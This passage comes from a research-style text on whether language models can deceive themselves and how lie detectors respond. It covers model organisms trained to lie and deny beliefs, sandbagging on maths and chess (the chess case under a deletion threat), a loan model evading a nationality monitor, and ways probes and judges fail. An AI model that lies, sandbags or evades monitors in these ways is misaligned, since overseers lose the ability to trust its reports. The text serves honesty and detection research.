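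The evidence for a motive is strong by the standards of this field, because opposite rewards produced opposite recommendations on the same kind of choice, which a fixed bias could not do. The evidence for a false belief is much weaker. "Take the gamble" is advice, and advice is not true or false in the way a claim about a seal is. The model's claim that its advice follows the principles is a better candidate for a false belief. That claim was often false, and the principles were in the prompt, so the model's data favoured the opposite conclusion, as in the cases Mele has in mind. But Howe and Carroll did not test whether the models believed the claim. A model that knew it was violating the principles could have written the same argument to hide that.

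Mele also requires the biased treatment of the data to cause the belief. In the main version of the four recommendation tasks, the prompt asked the model for its view of the right answer before it worked through the principles. The model may therefore have been arguing for an answer it had already settled on. When Howe and Carroll told the models simply to follow the principles, the models complied more often on average, though in most tasks their compliance still declined over training.

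Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the chain of thought misrepresents what produced the answer. A chain of thought can faithfully record a biased process, or it can present a sound argument that had no effect on the answer. Gemini had only the text, so its ratings can't show whether the bias was in the process or only in the text. The trained models' reasoning looks like the critical reflection in Mele's longer list of conditions, but the ratings don't measure the doubt that he says accompanies it.

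A small change would bring the experiment closer to the definition. Suppose a gamble pays 1,000 with probability 0.4, for an average of 400, and the safe option pays 500. A researcher could ask the model trained to take risks and the model trained to avoid them which option is worth more on average, and then offer both models unrelated choices that depend on the answer. If both models get this right and differ only in their advice, training has changed their recommendations but not this belief. If the model trained to take risks also overvalues the gamble in its choices, training has bent a belief. Plain arithmetic may leave too little room for that. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer hypothesize that self-deception needs vagueness, so it might help to describe the odds in words, as a business plan might.

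### Following a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for motivated reasoning in the activations of three small models, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 3 4B. Each model answered every multiple-choice question without a hint, and then again with hints that pointed to each option in turn. A hint could be an expert's opinion, an answer inserted into the conversation as if the model had already given it, or a tag in the prompt that labelled one option as correct.

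Mirtaheri and Belkin call a response motivated if the model switches to the hinted option, resistant if it keeps its original answer despite the hint, and aligned if its original answer was already the hinted option. Nearly every response fell into one of these categories. Inserted answers caused the most switches, and tags caused the fewest. The models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and switched more often on common-sense questions.

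The researchers trained probes to recognise motivated responses, using only cases where the chain of thought never mentioned the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could separate responses that would be motivated from all others with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. These early probes separated motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though by a smaller margin for Llama.

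Another set of probes recovered which option the hint had favoured. In one layer of Qwen, on one set of questions, their accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (25 per cent) in the middle, and rose to 95 per cent near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the probes recovered the hint well even when the model's answer did not follow it, so the information was present whether or not it decided the answer.

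The word "motivated" promises more than these labels can deliver, because a hint from an expert is evidence. Say that a model gives option A a probability of 0.5, option B 0.3, and C and D 0.1 each. An expert who is right with probability a, and whose mistakes fall evenly on the other three options, then names B. The model should switch to B if

0.3a > 0.5 × (1 − a) ÷ 3,

which is true whenever a is above about 0.36. After hearing from an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, the model should give B a probability of about 0.84. Mirtaheri and Belkin would label that switch motivated, although any sensible reasoner would make it.

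The same calculation suggests that the probes might be detecting uncertainty. If the model had started with 0.97 on A and 0.01 on each of the others, the expert would have to be right more than 97 per cent of the time to justify a switch. Unsure models should therefore switch more often than confident ones, so a probe that detected only uncertainty would predict many of the switches. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't know which features their probes rely on.

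The other hints don't isolate a motive either. A tag that marks the correct choice works like an answer key. An answer inserted as if the model had already given it comes closest, since people often defend what they have already said. But a model could reasonably assume that it had reasons for its earlier answer, and the prompt then asked it to explain its reasoning. The hints also covered every option, so some pointed to the correct one, and a response labeled "motivated" could be a correction. The labels therefore don't show that the model held a false belief or had a motive.

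The models did explain their answers wrongly, leaving out a hint that had changed the answer, as in Turpin and colleagues' experiments. But rationalising a choice doesn't show that a model has a false belief about the subject of the question.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with their users, looks like a better case for a motive, since developers train models partly on human ratings and people tend to rate agreement highly. However, a user's opinion may also be evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence by asking for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed person's opinion, and with the user's own. If the answers were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75, the rise to 0.60 might be a reasonable response to someone else's view, and the further 0.15 would be sycophancy. They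 found such extra shifts in judgments about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was culturally acceptable.

They also ask each model how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should have reached. This tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, without requiring the right answer. A model that normally reacts too little to evidence can move closer to the calculated probability when a user pushes it, so sycophancy sometimes reduces the error. Atwell and colleagues treat the stated probabilities as behavioural commitments and make no claim about what underlies them. In terms of the seals example, they measured how far the report moved but not the choices.

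Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that approval is the main cause, at least on questions of fact. They tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that the models could answer correctly, adding a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and the rate rose with the source's stated accuracy. When the researchers told the models that only a private grader would see their answers, the user's mistaken belief influenced those answers about as much as when the user would see them.

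A model that was only humouring its user should have answered the private grader differently, so the result is fair evidence that the models weren't seeking approval when they answered. It doesn't rule out a preference left over from training. The models did follow an unsupported claim more often when the user made it than when a neutral third party did, and rewards for agreement during training could have taught them to give users' claims too much weight. To show this, a researcher would have to train some models with rewards for agreement and comparable ones with rewards for disagreement, then see which way their choices moved.

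Removing sycophancy may also make a model worse at learning from evidence. When users made a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent. When a source described as trustworthy made the same suggestions, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent. Shapira and colleagues also removed a tiny set of parameters that supported sycophancy in open models, and the models then became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. The network seems to use some of the same machinery for deferring to a user and for learning from evidence, which makes it harder to say that a motive has bent the result.

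### Models in character

Some effects of personas are plain bias. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) told models to answer reasoning questions as various personas. Scores were 33 per cent lower on average for a physically disabled persona than for an able-bodied one. Since the persona gains nothing from failing a test, a stereotype explains this better than a motive does. The effects of political personas are more ambiguous. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), partisan personas made models' endorsement of persuasive messages markedly more polarised, but the paper warns against treating such responses as stable attitudes.

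In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models without personas the materials from four studies of political reasoning in people. In one study, people had moved towards their party's position on an energy law after learning that they would have to justify their party affiliation. No model's responses correlated strongly with the human pattern, and giving some models demographic profiles in one of the studies didn't change this. Only three models answered often enough to be compared on all four studies. The result counts against the idea that models simply copy human motivated reasoning from their training text. It is weaker evidence on whether models can have motives of their own, because a cue that relies on party loyalty should have little effect on a model without a party.

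The most striking evidence comes from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, in which Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse real data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. A short paragraph in the prompt gave Claude one of two opposing beliefs about the question. Every prompt asked for rigorous analysis, and none asked for a particular result. In each run, Claude fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

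Runs with opposing beliefs reached systematically different conclusions. On immigration, the gap between their average estimates was 72 per cent of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who analysed the same data. Part of the gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes. These comparisons include only the 137 of 160 analyses in which a separate reviewing model found no major methodological error.

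The records of the runs also show how the bias entered. The two sides had nearly identical results after the first round, but the gap widened as they decided what to try next, and again when they picked an analysis to report. Given similar negative estimates, a run with the anti-immigration belief accepted the estimate as a finding, while a run with the pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. Mele describes Sam treating the signs of an affair in the same lopsided way.

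The reported findings are biased whatever the model believed, even if anyone with a firm opinion may reasonably check a surprising result more carefully. An estimate should summarise the data alone. If the analyst's opinion influenced the choice of estimate, a reader who shares that opinion and combines it with the estimate counts the opinion twice.

Miao and colleagues measured those findings, not credence, so the model may have been role-playing. A researcher could delete the paragraph that assigned the belief, keep the record of the 100 analyses, and then offer each run tickets on the result of a fixed analysis of new data. If the two sides then chose alike, the assigned belief had affected only what they reported. If they still chose differently, each might be relying on a slanted record it had built up, which Mele's account also allows as a kind of self-deception.

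## What present lie detectors respond to

A network that deceived itself in any of these three senses would give a false answer that isn't an ordinary lie. A detector that responds only to lying should classify the answer as honest, while one that responds to falsehood, or to information anywhere in the network that contradicts the answer, should flag it. The way each kind of detector works suggests whether it would flag the answer.

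The divided model books flights to Canberra but answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. Its chain of thought can't mention Canberra when it answers, because the answer could then draw on that text and access would not be blocked. A judge that reads the chain of thought should therefore find nothing suspicious unless it knows the capital. Lie probes and the classifier on unrelated questions learn to separate models instructed to deceive from models instructed to be honest. They should not flag the divided model either, because it isn't trying to deceive anyone and can say in good faith that it didn't lie. A truth probe should flag it, because the network represents Canberra as the capital.

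The maintenance model is a case of divergence if it sincerely calls the seal safe while its choices imply that the seal probably isn't. Lie probes should not flag the statement, because it is sincere. A truth probe's output would depend on which of the two beliefs it read. A judge could notice the conflict if the statement and the purchase of expensive cover appeared in the same conversation, but a lying model would produce the same conflict. If a reward has distorted the belief itself, nothing in the network has to contradict the answer, so no detector should flag it.

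The predictions in this table are original to this text, and nobody has tested them on a self-deceived model.

| Detector | Lie | Blocked access | Divergence | Motivated distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the conversation and chain of thought | Flag, if the reasoning shows the lie | Pass, unless the judge knows the answer | Flag only if words and choices appear together | Pass, though the reasoning may look strained |
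| Lie probe on the answer | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Lie probe on a follow-up question | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Classifier on unrelated questions | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Truth probe | Flag | Flag | Depends on which belief it reads | Pass |

Much of the evidence suggests that lie probes often respond to something other than lying, and truth probes to something other than truth, contrary to the assumption behind the table.

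### Lies instilled by training

Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms to test detectors on lies that came from training rather than a prompt. One invents academic citations when answering questions about AI safety. Another makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The Gender Secret models, which include the one that translated the sentence about the bakery, act on a belief about the user's gender and deny having it.

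The researchers made that model from an ordinary one, Qwen 3.6 27B. They first gave Qwen instructions saying that the user was female, that it should reason about this whenever it mattered, and that it must deny knowing if asked. They collected its responses to about 2,000 invented questions and some trivia, and discarded every transcript whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Another model made small corrections to the rest. The researchers then removed the instructions from the transcripts and fine-tuned Qwen on them, so that it would behave the same way without being instructed to.

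Since the training transcripts included reasoning, the model might have learned to write about a belief that it didn't have. The researchers therefore set new tasks in which the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. The Gender Secret models built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the intended belief in 60 per cent of these tasks on average, and those built on Qwen 3.6 in 78 per cent. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new maths problems. Many of the tasks had acceptable answers that didn't depend on the belief, so even a firmly held belief needn't show up every time.

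The detectors then judged answers to 78 questions about the user's gender and 80 about other matters, such as the user's age or hair colour. The model denies knowing in both cases, but only its denials about gender are lies. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance. The middle two columns are medians, and the last shows results for an untrained Qwen 3.5 given the original Gender Secret instructions.

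| Detector | Varied prompted lies | Trained lies | Gender Secret by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Lie probe on a follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Judge reading the chain of thought | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The answer probe and the classifier fail even when the model is only following instructions, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. The classifier was trained on honest and false answers to science questions, and the answer probe on unfinished factual statements that followed instructions to be honest or to deceive. Neither seems to generalize from this training data to denials of knowledge.

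The follow-up probe works well on the instructed model and much less well on trained ones. Cooney and colleagues attribute the drop to fine-tuning, which might have either hidden the signal of a lie or turned the denial into a habit. A model that denies out of habit isn't lying, so the probe would be correct not to flag it.

A short calculation shows how much of the drop wrong labels could explain. Suppose that a share s of the answers labelled as lies aren't lies, and that the detector treats them like honest answers. Then

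measured balanced accuracy − 0.5 = (1 − s) × (true balanced accuracy − 0.5).

Mislabelling can't fully explain why both probes scored lower on trained lies than on prompted ones. If it were the only cause, about half the labels would have to be wrong to lower the follow-up probe's score from 0.81 to 0.65, and 94 per cent to lower the answer probe's from 0.85 to 0.52. Both probes judged the same answers, so the share of wrong labels must be the same for both. Mislabelling could still explain much of the follow-up probe's drop.

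The answer probe also does better than 0.52 suggests. Its AUROC on the trained lies was 0.75, so it often ranked a lie above an honest answer. But its threshold, set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers, worked poorly on the trained models. An auditor who doesn't already know which answers are lies would have trouble choosing a better threshold.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's 0.82 is partly an artefact. They kept only transcripts whose reasoning showed the belief, which favours a detector that reads reasoning. The judge does badly without such text. On prompted lies, it scored 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 for Gemma 3 27B, which don't write separate reasoning before answering. It scored 0.85 for Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model that does.

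### If the reasoning never mentioned the secret

Suppose the Gender Secret model behaved as before, except that its reasoning never mentioned the user's gender. It would still choose feminine endings in French and say that it had no information about the user's gender. The judge's only evidence would be a plausible denial.

This model might be lying without writing anything down. It might have learned the denial as a reflex, so that it has access to the information but doesn't need it for that reply. Or the computations behind the denial might lack access to the information that the translation uses, and then the model would meet the access definition. It would meet the divergence definition only if it also believed its own denial, which would be a false belief about itself, as in Funkhouser and Fernández's account of Sam. The motivated-distortion definition wouldn't apply to the model's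 belief about the user's gender, because training the model to deny that belief hasn't distorted the belief.

Cooney and colleagues' tests can't show how detectors would respond to such a model, because their filter would have discarded its transcripts. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied a similar model in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to obey instructions written in a simple letter-shifting cipher and to deny knowing about them. The model obeyed new instructions in the same cipher, so it could evidently decode them, but when asked what an instruction meant, it replied that it wasn't aware of any. The researchers ran it with reasoning switched off by default, so no text showed how it had arrived at the denial.

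Wang and colleagues label these denials as lies. The model's obedience is good evidence that it has the information and uses it. But that doesn't show whether the denial also depends on the information, because a reflex or blocked access would produce the same transcripts.

### What a model can confess

When Wang and colleagues asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not, the average AUROC across five settings was 0.82. Their best method, which used a model with extra training in honesty, raised this only to 0.88.

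Some models also confess to things they haven't done. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which had not been given a hidden objective, and it falsely confessed four times. It answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, but no when the question used the word "secret" instead. A copy trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers gave the same two answers and denied having had that training. On questions about four hidden behaviours used in the model organisms, the ordinary Llama falsely confessed 17.5 to 20 per cent of the time, compared with at most 2.5 per cent for the two Qwen models. Since many earlier model organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, their confessions and denials are weak evidence about what they know.

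Cooney and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to train models to admit lies more reliably when asked about them. This might work on a model that knows it lied, but the divided model has no lie to admit. If asked whether its answer about Australia was honest, its sincere reply is yes, and a reward for sincerity would reinforce that reply.

Trainers might instead reward a confession whenever they know that the answer was false. The model could then learn which subjects it tends to get wrong and confess on those. Its confessions might be accurate, but they wouldn't show that it had lied or that its report pathway had gained access to the truth, because anyone with a record of its past mistakes could make the same predictions.

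*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model may not have been concealing anything. The researchers showed a model worked examples in which a star marked the correct option, then put a star beside a wrong one. One question was about the best way to record the size, number and weight of fish in several places. Without a star, the model correctly chose a chart. With a star beside "a graph", it chose the graph and explained, without mentioning the star, that graphs suit comparisons of quantities.

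The researchers labelled this a lie about how the model had reached its answer. They later suggested that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to what decided the answer. If so, the model is making up a plausible reason without hiding the real one, and training it to admit the lie would mean teaching it to report something it can't access.

The star is in the prompt, so the model can presumably still use it while writing the explanation. But the model may have no internal record that the star determined its answer. If it has no such record, the case resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it adds two numbers, and the model isn't self-deceived.

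Hopkins and colleagues point out that models identified lies better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. This fits the idea that models can't inspect the causes of their own answers, since judging a transcript doesn't require them to. The comparison is imperfect because the simplest version of the direct question required a single-letter answer, while the third-person version let the model write out its reasons first. The researchers also suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character. Both explanations could be true, and neither requires the model to have a hidden belief.

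### Detectors that learn one kind of lie

The starred answers came from one of 12 settings in which Hopkins and colleagues elicited lies. Together, the settings produced about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. In the chess setting, they warned a model in the prompt that it would be deleted if its rating rose above 1,200, and the model then passed over a move that led to mate in two. In another setting, a model spoke for a drug company and blamed a recall on faulty packaging when the cause was possible contamination.

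Versions of Gemma 3 were fine-tuned to answer "did you lie?" on half of the lie types, then tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training set, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest, barely better than asking a model without this training. Adding more kinds of lies to the training data didn't help. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts alone.

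The results suggest that the detectors had learned to respond to similarities between settings more than to an intention to mislead. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped them recognise another, the deliberate mistakes at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. If they had learned to detect intent, it should have mattered less whether two settings looked alike.

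Hopkins and colleagues offer two explanations besides lack of access, both about the labels. First, a model that changes its answer to agree with a user may be unsure and react to the framing, with no plan to mislead. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels for a related behaviour, in which models favour text presented as their own, 46 per cent were unstable. Second, the prompt may have changed what the model believes, so that a model playing the drug company's spokesman believes the packaging was faulty while it is in character. A detector trained on such cases would learn to recognise agreement or a change of role.

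The researchers didn't look inside the models to test any of these explanations. The 0.95 on familiar types shows that the labels follow some consistent pattern, but that pattern could be a superficial cue.

### Role-play and obedience

A truth probe doesn't depend on recognising a lie, so it might seem safer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception on models playing characters with false beliefs. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For every question, three models each gave a correct answer as an ordinary assistant and a false one in character.

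The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if the character would believe it. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user receives the same false information either way. Like other loose definitions of lying, it doesn't require the model to hold the contrary belief when it makes the statement.

Most of the probes did well at first on Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true answer followed "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the character. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt and tested the probes again. The AUROC of Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning it usually gave the true answer a higher deception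 score than the false one.

A reasonable explanation for this reversal is that a model playing a flat-earther might treat "did you lie?" as a question about the character, who is arguably lying if he says the Earth is round. But the probe did almost perfectly in a separate test in which a character privately held a false belief that she might or might not express. It did badly when the correct answer broke a formatting instruction. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, a model could answer "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. The probe's AUROC was 0.14, meaning it usually rated the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more honest than the correct one that didn't. Seven of the eight earlier probes also scored below chance on this test, and the eighth failed completely on the private-belief test.

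Lie detectors can't be responding only to obedience either. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two others, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other misleading cues probably remain.

The researchers also trained a probe on simple facts, adding questions on which the prompt demanded the wrong answer. On those questions the true answer disobeys the prompt, which separates truth from obedience. For Llama, the probe's AUROC was 0.98 whether or not the true and false answers shared a prompt. Its perfect scores on the tests for misleading cues are less impressive, because the researchers had designed its training with those cues in mind. The result with characters is better evidence that a model still represents ordinary facts while it says the opposite in character. But the table of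 predictions suggests that a probe that detects those facts would flag an actor, a liar and the divided model, so it can't separate the divided model from the other two.

Judges can also respond to something other than lying. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. It attached the same reply to each: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest, but its wording could not distinguish the two groups. Three judge models still separated them with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76.

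The judges apparently used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. One judge's own ability to answer a question predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. This works because language models learn from much of the same text. A judge that knows Australia's capital could therefore flag the mistaken, lying, divided and converted models alike, without any evidence of what each one believes. EleutherAI's best judge was told to treat any confident false claim as deceptive, so it was partly a fact-checker.

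Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of activations, were less dependable. EleutherAI tested five across a wider range of deceptions, and all five gave honest answers significantly higher deception scores than dishonest ones on at least one dataset.

### Whether the labels are right

Each of these scores depends on correct labels for the lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the correctly labelled examples they need. Their main concern is strategic deception, in which a model says something because of the effect it will have on someone else's beliefs. They describe several kinds of behaviour that look like strategic deception but may not be.

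Some deceptive behaviour is a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as though it needed the toilet, only because whining has got it into the garden before. It need not have any idea of what its owner believes. One way to test whether it does is to see if it gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. Smith and colleagues draw the same distinction for a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries in more critical language. It might have planned to fool the monitor, or it might only have picked up a habit of harsher wording. If it was a habit, the model could deny that nationality mattered without lying.

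Role-play is a different problem. Researchers often get a model to lie by putting it in a fictional situation, but a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying. In one test, a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also wrote that it had snapped to attention with adrenaline in its veins. When asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini seems to have been writing a story, in which case it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

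A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it usually kept saying so under questioning unless it was given strong evidence or manipulative prompts. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. They infer that the plain statement had changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was honestly mistaken when it called itself Qwen, even though it says otherwise elsewhere. A method that asks a question neutrally, asks again under pressure and labels a changed answer as a lie would misclassify this kind of mistake.

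Researchers who try to detect statements the model knows to be false, instead of strategic deception, still face these problems because they must establish what the model believed when it made each statement. Labels based on the chain of thought are more reliable for current models. But they mark deception as honest if it never appears in the reasoning, so a detector that catches only the lies that do appear there would appear to catch every lie.

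Testing lie detectors is circular, because showing that a statement is a lie requires proving that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore contain only the lies that some existing method can find. Suppose that a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. A new detector catches 54 of those 60 but only 4 of the other 40. Researchers who rely on the reasoning will test the detector on the 60 and report that it catches 90 per cent of lies, when the true figure is 58 per cent.

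The bias would be worse for self-deception. If a model's access to the truth is blocked, its reasoning can't reveal the truth when it answers, so the test set would include none of its false answers. A detector could score perfectly on that test set, and we still wouldn't know whether it works on such models.

Wang and colleagues give a partial reply by showing that their models answer truthfully once the pressure to lie is gone. They also trained models to be honest on unrelated material, which raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 per cent, and certain prompts raised it further to 65. Since this training included none of the relevant facts, the models must already have had them. That rules out ignorance, but the models may have been unable to access the facts before training, because the training could have created the access. The result from prompts alone is better evidence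 that access was not blocked.

Wang and colleagues are more cautious about a model trained to get maths problems wrong unless a password appears in the prompt, because it might believe its wrong answers. To check, they had the model write the user's next message. The imagined user called the solution wrong 77 per cent of the time when it was wrong, but also 40 per cent of the time when it was right. As an error detector, this has a balanced accuracy of only (0.77 + 0.60) ÷ 2, or about 0.69. Showing the model its own solutions and asking whether they contained false statements worked better, with an AUROC of 0.87. They call the evidence that the model usually knows its wrong answers are wrong significant but not definitive.

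Cooney and colleagues respond by verifying the belief with one kind of evidence and looking for the lie in another. Their tasks on new material test whether the model acts on the belief, while most of their detectors use the answer, the activations or replies to later questions. This circularity does less harm when the two sources of evidence are largely independent. But they used reasoning text to select the training transcripts and partly to score the new tasks, so the sources weren't independent for the judge. They also say that making a belief visible to one method may make it easier to detect with others.

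Another reply is to ask less of a detector. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can yet check whether detectors trained on simple lies will fail on strategic ones. Cooney and colleagues think that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes but might still help auditors decide where to look. A truth probe that flagged the divided model would be useful for that purpose, even if what it found wasn't a lie. It wouldn't help with a bent belief, because the probe would find nothing that contradicts the answer.

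## Which definition can be tested, and how

A truth probe could flag an actor, a liar or the divided model. To call a model self-deceived, a researcher needs a definition whose conditions she can check by experiment, preferably without relying on the model's reports about itself. The definition should distinguish self-deception from lying and ordinary error, and it should be clear whether it applies to a single answer or only to a pattern of answers.

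| Demand | Access | Divergence | Motivated distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she measure it without trusting the model's word? | Yes, if she can read and change the activations | She can measure the gap this way, but sincerity is harder | Yes, if she can vary the incentive |
| Does it separate self-deception from lying? | Yes, if she tried hard enough to get a candid answer | Only with separate evidence of sincerity | Yes, if she infers the belief from choices |
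| Does it separate self-deception from error? | From ignorance, but not from an accidental block | Yes, because an honest mistake leaves no gap | Yes, by comparison with a copy that had no incentive |
| Does it apply to one answer? | To one question, over many runs | To a pattern of choices | To a model, and to one answer only as a probability |

### What each definition can establish

Divergence is the easiest to measure because it requires only the model's words and choices. A researcher can therefore test a model even if its developer keeps the network private. She can offer the model lottery tickets so that she doesn't have to guess its attitude to risk, and she doesn't need to determine whether its statements were sincere.

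But divergence is also the least specific of the three definitions, because lying, reflexes, blocked access and playing a character can all produce a gap too, and a gap is not evidence of sincerity.

A single mismatch between what a system does and what it reports shows even less, because it can happen by chance. Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to report doing so. Over many runs, it reports trading equally often whether or not it traded, so the trade has no influence on the report. But in a quarter of the runs it trades and doesn't admit it, and any one of those runs looks like deceit.

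The access definition is better at excluding lies. If a model still answers falsely when it has every reason to be candid, blocked access explains the false answer better than lying does.

The weak premise is that the researcher has found a reason that would persuade a liar to tell the truth. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning may be unreliable while a model is keeping up a lie, which is when she needs it. Suppose that 10 of 100 suspect models have blocked access and the other 90 are liars, 18 of whom would never tell the truth. However many prompts she tries, at least 28 models will still answer falsely, and only 10 of them have blocked access. She should therefore never be more than 36 per cent confident that any one of them has blocked access.

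She can also give the model too much of the answer. Cooney and colleagues suggest that starting a model's reply with "The answer is" may leave its beliefs unchanged, but that supplying part of the answer may change them. If she starts the divided model's reply with "Canb", it will probably finish the word, whether or not its report pathway had access to the capital.

Testing the motivated-distortion definition requires counterfactual runs that change the incentive but keep the evidence the same. A single run can't show what the model would have believed under a different incentive.

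Even these describe a model better than an answer. Say that a copy of the maintenance model trained without a reward wrongly believes that 20 of 100 worn seals are safe, and that a copy rewarded for saying "safe" believes this about 50. If the reward never corrected a mistake, it accounts for 30 of the 50 errors. The chance that it caused any particular one is then

(50 − 20) ÷ 50 = 60 per cent.

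Even two copies trained identically could disagree about some seals, so comparing the copies seal by seal wouldn't be conclusive. An incentive in the prompt is easier to study because the researcher can ask the same network the same question with and without it.

### A combined test

No definition meets all four demands, but a researcher could run their tests in sequence. The following test is a new proposal and has not been tried as a whole.

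1. Is the truth present and used? The researcher finds an internal state that carries the truth, changes it, and checks whether the model's choices change.
2. Does the report stay false when candour pays? She gives the model reasons to answer truthfully without changing its parameters.
3. Does the belief move with the incentive? She compares copies that had the same evidence and different incentives, using choices that the incentive never covered.

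The order of the steps matters because a model that lacks the correct information will answer falsely however strong the incentive to answer honestly. The last step takes the most compute, since it usually requires training more networks.

Like Gur and Sackeim's criteria, the test looks for two beliefs, one true and one false, with each guiding different choices. If the truth guided all of the model's choices, there would seem to be no false belief for an incentive to shift, and the first and last steps would seem to conflict.

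Suppose the maintenance model calls a worn seal safe, even when the researcher promises it points for accuracy. It pays a high price for insurance, but pays less when she changes its internal state to represent the seal as sound. It also plans few inspections, while a copy trained without a reward for reassurance plans many. The high price reflects an accurate belief about the seal, while the few inspections reflect a false one that the reward seems to have produced. If both copies planned the same inspections and only their answers differed, the false answer would look more like a reflex.

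The second step needs several controls. One is to tell the model to drop any role. Smith and colleagues found that, in one set of honesty tests, telling Gemini "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always got it to drop the character it had taken on. Another control is to reword the question without giving the model any reason to be honest. If the answer becomes true anyway, the original wording was probably triggering a reflex.

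The researcher should also ask about seals that are sound, because a model that calls every seal unsafe as soon as she offers points hasn't admitted anything. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a similar control for probes. Its tests use seven of Cooney and colleagues' types of model organism, and compare each model's lies about its hidden goal with its honest denials of goals it doesn't have. A probe that only recognises denials should fail this comparison. But these tests, like the earlier ones, include only lies that the chain of thought reveals, so they can't show how a probe would respond to blocked access.

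The third step should include falsehoods that gain the model nothing. In Shkolnikov's trading example, denying a trade that took place protects the profits, while admitting to one that never happened brings no benefit. If a model favours both falsehoods equally, the benefit doesn't explain its inaccuracy.

These are the results to expect in five cases:

| Case | Is the truth present and used? | Does the report stay false when candour pays? | Does the belief move with the incentive? |
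|---|---|---|---|
| Error | No | Yes | No |
| Lie | Yes | No | No, though the report may |
| Reflex | Sometimes | Yes, while the trigger is present | No, though the words may |
| Replaced belief | No, or only as an unused trace | Yes | Only if an incentive replaced it |
| Self-deception | Yes | Yes | Yes |

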